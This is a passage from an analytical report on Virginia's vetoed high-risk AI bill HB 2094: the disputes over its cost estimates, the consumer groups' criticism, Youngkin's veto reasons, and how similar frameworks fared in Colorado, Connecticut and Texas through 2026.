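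The figure may, however, be 17 percent of $1.71 billion, Kovacevich's value for Virginia's AI sector, which comes to $290.7 million. Ball had quoted an estimate from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost up to 17 percent of corporate spending on AI. The close match could be a coincidence.

If Chamber of Progress calculated the figure that way, it is probably much too high. The calculation would apply the maximum cost of a far more burdensome law to Virginia's whole AI sector, including companies that build nothing high-risk. A sector's value also differs from what companies spend on AI. But the calculation would leave out banks, employers and landlords outside the AI sector that use AI, though many of the bill's duties fell on them. Ball used the same European research as a rough guide to American costs, and noted that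 the usual range was 5 to 15 percent.

A figure of "nearly $30 million" appeared after the veto. One National Law Review article credited it to "industry analysts", while another, *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), gave it as the cost to AI developers without naming a source. Someone may have dropped a zero from $290 million, which would give $29 million, or the figure may be a separate estimate that covers only developers.

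The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), another opponent, estimated that the bill would cost small businesses $10,000 to $500,000 each a year and large ones possibly more than $10 million each. The small-business range is too wide to be much use to a governor weighing the bill. Ding wrote that the industry's figures "border on fraud" but offered no estimate of her own.

### Support for the amended bill

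Maldonado answered the idea that the bill came from elsewhere by describing the work done on it in Virginia. She told a Senate committee on 12 February that the work had taken more than a year and involved "tens and tens of stakeholders", according to Andrews in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*. She said every one of them had got something out of the bill and had failed to get something into it.

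The changes between drafts support her account of bargaining, but they don't show where the first draft came from. A sponsor can start from Colorado's text and still spend a year negotiating over it.

According to Andrews, representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the Senate committee that they now supported the bill as amended. This may be because the committee's substitute of 12 February had just removed the audits and most of the other duties that the House had added. The changes did not win over Republicans, and the bill passed along party lines, with a House vote of 51 to 47.

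### The criticism that the bill was too weak

Maldonado lost the support of consumer groups through the concessions that helped with business. In a letter to Virginia's senators on 16 February, EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America shared the bill's goal but opposed it unless legislators amended it. They wanted an outright ban on discriminatory AI tools, no rebuttable presumptions, and a right for individuals to sue. They also asked senators to protect workers by deleting the clause that excluded people acting in an employment context.

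Consumer Reports took the same position. It asked for a requirement that developers test their products for disparate impact and a ban on selling products where that impact was unjustified. Disparate impact means worse outcomes for a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. Consumer Reports also wanted to remove the provision that let companies fix violations before the state sued.

EPIC argued in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) that companies would decide for themselves that the bill didn't apply to them. It pointed to New York City's Local Law 144, a 2021 law on automated hiring tools. That law had similar definitions, and many employers had not complied with it. Ball described the same weakness in that law, saying a business could escape it by having a person glance at the AI's recommendations.

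EPIC overstated its complaint that the bill covered only systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" consequential decisions. It left out the rest of the phrase, "or be a substantial factor in making" them, though the omission matters less because Virginia defined a substantial factor so narrowly.

Its complaint about exempting whole industries is stronger. HB 2094 classed insurance decisions as consequential but exempted insurers that state regulators already supervised for unfair discrimination. The health care exemption was also broad. Ball, who thought the bills weren't worth their cost, gave the example of a hospital AI system that recommended less care for Black patients because it had learned from past spending, which was lower for them. HB 2094 would probably not have covered that system, because the bill exempted health care providers whose AI made recommendations that a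 clinician had to carry out.

Industry's complaint about cost and EPIC's complaint about loopholes could both have been right. If a cautious company accepted that the bill covered its tools, it would have paid for the assessments and the risk management programme, while a less careful competitor could have read the definitions narrowly and done nothing. After Youngkin rejected the bill, EPIC's Kara Williams said in the group's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that EPIC was "pleased to see it vetoed" and hoped to work with Virginia's lawmakers on a stronger bill the following year.

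## Youngkin's veto and what happened to the framework afterwards

HB 2094 reached Youngkin with almost no Republican support. The House first passed it on 4 February 2025 by 51 votes to 47, with every Democrat in favour, according to the roll calls in FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties*. By then the House had changed the 27 January rewrite again, adopting a later substitute from its Appropriations Committee and some amendments from Maldonado. The Senate passed its own version on 19 February by 21 to 19, also along party lines.

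Some accounts date the bill's passage to 20 February, when the House accepted the Senate's text by 52 votes to 46. The extra yes vote came from N. Baxter Ennis, a Republican who had voted no on 4 February. He may have changed his vote because the Senate had since removed most of the House's additions.

The bill went to Youngkin on 11 March, and he vetoed it on 24 March, the last day he had to act. Andrews noted in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (2025) that he could have sent it back with amendments instead. He proposed amendments to 159 bills that session and vetoed 157, according to Courthouse News' *Virginia Democrats take aim at gun control vetoes during reconvene session* (2025).

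Overriding a veto in Virginia requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. At full attendance, Democrats would have needed votes from 16 Republican delegates and six Republican senators. House Democrats tried to override 13 of the 157 vetoes on 2 April, and the Senate took up none, as Schmidt reported in *Democrats fail to override Youngkin vetoes in largely symbolic showdown* (2025).

HB 2094 was almost certainly not one of the 13. Both news reports describe override attempts on subjects such as guns, voting and the minimum wage, and neither mentions AI. The legislative tracker LegiPlex lists the bill's veto as "sustained" without a vote count, though it gives a count of 50 to 46 for a collective bargaining bill that Democrats tried to save.

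### The reasons Youngkin gave

In his veto message of about 300 words, *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), Youngkin wrote that he supported responsible governance of AI and pointed to his Executive Order 30 of 2024, which set safeguards for the executive branch's use of AI and created a task force of industry experts. But the order was not a substitute for HB 2094, because safeguards on state agencies do not help someone turned down by a private employer or landlord.

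Youngkin gave the most space to his economic argument. He said his administration had helped launch 10,000 startups and added thousands of technology jobs, and that the bill would put this progress at risk. He expected it to harm job creation, investment and the availability of new technology. However, the startup figure measures earlier growth, and he did not estimate how large the bill's effects would be.

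Youngkin also argued that laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers. He didn't name any law that, like the bill, required companies to look for discrimination in advance.

Youngkin called the framework too "rigid" for such a fast-moving industry but didn't identify any provision that would soon be out of date. At least one part of the bill was fairly flexible. According to Andrews, deployers could follow industry-supported frameworks instead of writing their own risk management plan, and the publishers of those frameworks can update them without waiting for the legislature.

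Youngkin's point about smaller firms without large legal departments was better supported, because the bill had no small-business exemption. He could have proposed one as an amendment, but he didn't. This suggests he objected to the whole approach, which fits his closing statement that government should enable innovators rather than burden business owners.

Youngkin did not mention Colorado, Europe, the working group or FPF in his veto message, and he gave no figure for the cost of compliance. National Law Review placed the unexplained estimate of nearly $30 million between two sentences summarising the message, so readers could easily mistake it for his.

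### Lobbyists' arguments and the mood in Washington

Opponents had already made Youngkin's points about existing law and small firms in letters asking him to reject the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made both points. ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of a conservative network of state legislators, wrote on 28 February that Virginia should keep relying on its consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws. Youngkin's message did not include the complaints that the bill was European or that it repeated Colorado's mistakes.

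The overlap doesn't show that the letters persuaded him. Opponents of business regulation often make both arguments, and ALEC Action asked Youngkin to continue his administration's "consistent and principled regulatory approach". If that description was accurate, he may not have needed persuading, and the lobbyists may have chosen arguments they knew he liked.

The federal government had also turned against AI regulation. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, and his administration warned of "excessive regulation". Pluribus News reported that by March, venture capital and free-market groups were urging the administration to override state AI laws. Andrews noted that the veto was in line with the priorities of the White House and the Republican Congress, but Youngkin didn't mention federal policy, and his stated reasons didn't depend on who was president.

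### Texas and Connecticut in 2025

Earlier in March, Capriglione had abandoned his own bill based on Colorado's framework. The replacement bill dealt mainly with the Texas government's use of AI. It also aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating by political viewpoint or inciting crime. Texas enacted it that June.

Pluribus News concluded that a Republican version of Colorado's law was now unlikely. AI regulation had seemed likely to spread the way privacy law had. Nineteen states had passed consumer privacy laws, most of them based on an industry-approved framework that Virginia first enacted in 2021. But Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Pluribus News that nobody had expected strong AI regulation from Republican states such as Texas. He blamed short legislative sessions and budget crises for some of the year's failures.

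Maroney had published the full text of Connecticut's 2025 SB 2 the week Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094. According to MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut’s SB 2* (2025), he promised to "stay as close as possible to the Colorado bill", but he narrowed the substantial factor test so that an AI output had to alter the outcome of a decision rather than just assist in making it. Companies would have had to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it affected at least 1,000 consumers.

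His bill also put duties on integrators, which his 2024 bill had not. MultiState noted that the original version of HB 2094 had introduced this role, so Connecticut and Virginia may have borrowed from each other. Both sponsors could also have taken the role from a draft they shared in the working group.

Governor Lamont still feared that regulation would drive startups out of Connecticut. MultiState thought Colorado's law and the progress of similar bills in Maryland, Texas and Virginia might ease his worry about Connecticut acting almost alone. Within about five weeks, Youngkin had vetoed Virginia's bill, Capriglione had abandoned his bill in Texas, and Pluribus News had listed Maryland's among the bills that were dead or appeared to be. Connecticut's 2025 bill did not become law either.

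### The working group without FPF

The political attacks continued after FPF withdrew from the working group. On 7 April 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), sent Polonetsky a letter demanding the names of all FPF staff who had worked with the group since January 2024, and a list of its meetings with every participant's name. FPF had never published the group's membership beyond the steering committee.

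Cruz listed HB 2094, Capriglione's original Texas bill and the Colorado AI Act as "state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance", though only Colorado's was a law. He cited no source for FPF's help with Virginia's bill, and FPF had already denied any part in the Texas bill. His letter is weak evidence about who wrote HB 2094, but it shows how far suspicion of FPF's involvement had spread.

He also asked whether the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) had left the group because of a Trump order to end "equity-related" federal grants. FPF held grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. It had said in its February statement that it neither sought nor received grant money for its work with the group. Even so, its federal grants gave it a reason to avoid a fight with the administration.

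In May 2025 a U.S. House committee took up a budget provision that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Members of the working group prepared an open letter against it, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*, and Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester approached the Republicans who had signed the group's letter the previous December. Maldonado told Privacy Daily that the proposal served only business interests.

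*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a joint letter by Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, opposed the moratorium. It lists all seven Democratic legislators on the steering committee but none of the three Republicans. In response to the usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws, the letter argued that Congress had no federal law to replace them.

Many Republicans did oppose the moratorium, but through a separate letter. Half of the 260 state lawmakers who signed it were Republicans, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*, and neither of its lead authors sat on the steering committee. MLex reported that Maldonado signed this letter too. On 1 July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Morgan Lewis' *Top Data Privacy, AI Developments of 2025* (2025). Republican legislators were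 evidently willing to defend their states' right to regulate AI even if they disliked bills such as HB 2094.

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy then set up a similar body, the State AI Policy Forum, and scheduled its first meeting for 26 September 2025. According to Kshirsagar's *The State AI Policy Forum* (2025), a steering committee of legislators would guide the topics, and sessions would be by invitation under the Chatham House Rule. This format is close to the working group's, but Kshirsagar and Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* both described the forum as new, so it is probably a successor in function rather than the old group with a new host.

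### Virginia's narrower bills

Maldonado had expected the veto and said in March that she was ready to bring the bill back in 2026. Her prospects seemed to improve in November 2025, when Democrats won the governorship and kept control of the legislature. But on 14 November she told the employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) that she would focus first on disclosure and transparency. She said federal threats to block state AI laws had forced legislators to change their approach.

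She planned to reintroduce HB 2094 for health care only, with some form of impact assessment, although the vetoed bill had exempted much of health care. She was also wary of letting individuals sue, and recalled that Democrats had lost control of the state after passing many laws quickly the last time they held it. She said too few people had the skills to carry out audits, which the Senate had cut from HB 2094.

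The federal threat became more concrete on 11 December, when Trump signed an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. The order threatened to withhold certain federal broadband money, which Cardinal News (2026) put at more than $800 million for Virginia. Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, had voted for HB 2094 a year earlier, but now said that no AI bill could put the broadband money at risk.

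His committee postponed Maldonado's bill on companion chatbots until the following year, along with a bill by Senator Saddam Salim on health insurers' use of AI. Maldonado blamed the order's "chilling effect". Salim, also a Democrat, thought his colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" for their caution, and doubted that his bill would have cost Virginia any money. He said Virginia's usual method is to "see what other states do, and then replicate what's good".

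The legislature passed several smaller measures, including an AI safety advisory board and a study of AI policies at public colleges. None of the measures Cardinal News listed revived the high-risk framework.

On 18 September 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger issued an order that dealt mostly with data centres but also created an AI task force (Beyer, *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers ‘accountable’*, 2026). *Executive Order 22 (2026)* (Governor of Virginia, 2026) describes AI companies as a source of risk to Virginians, a sharp change from Youngkin's emphasis on helping them grow. Imposing HB 2094's duties on private companies would still require a new statute.

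### Colorado and Connecticut in 2026

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. The state had delayed it until 30 June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026) reports that a federal court halted enforcement on 27 April at the parties' joint request. xAI would request an injunction only after the attorney general had finished writing rules, and he could not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on that request. The order also covered any replacement law passed that session.

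Colorado's legislators introduced such a replacement, SB 189, on 1 May and passed it on 9 May. Polis signed it on 14 May, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Colorado Legislature Doubles Back on Risk-Based AI Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

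The new law removes the core of the high-risk framework, including the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care (Morrison Foerster, 2026). SB 189 instead requires disclosure and documentation when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision (Wilson Sonsini, *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Under the bill as introduced, deployers had 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the technology's role in plain language, and people could ask for human review and correct wrong data.

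The credit union with a loan-scoring tool would therefore have to tell a rejected applicant about the tool, but this law would not require it to check the tool for discrimination first. A notice about one refused loan would not show the applicant a pattern of discrimination across thousands of loan decisions.

Connecticut kept more of the original concern with discrimination. Its SB 5 passed both chambers on 1 May 2026 and went to Lamont for signature. It covers automated decisions only in employment. Employers would have to give notice before a decision and the main reasons for an adverse one. The bill would amend the state's anti-discrimination laws to cover automated hiring tools that have a discriminatory effect, and courts could consider whether the employer had tested for bias. That amendment is closer to the outright ban EPIC had wanted in Virginia than to HB 2094's duty of care. It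 also builds on existing law, as the Chamber had asked Youngkin to do.

HB 2094 would have taken effect in July 2026, less than two months after Colorado repealed its law. If Youngkin had signed it, Virginia might have been the only state with the high-risk framework in force, unless its legislators had also rewritten their law.
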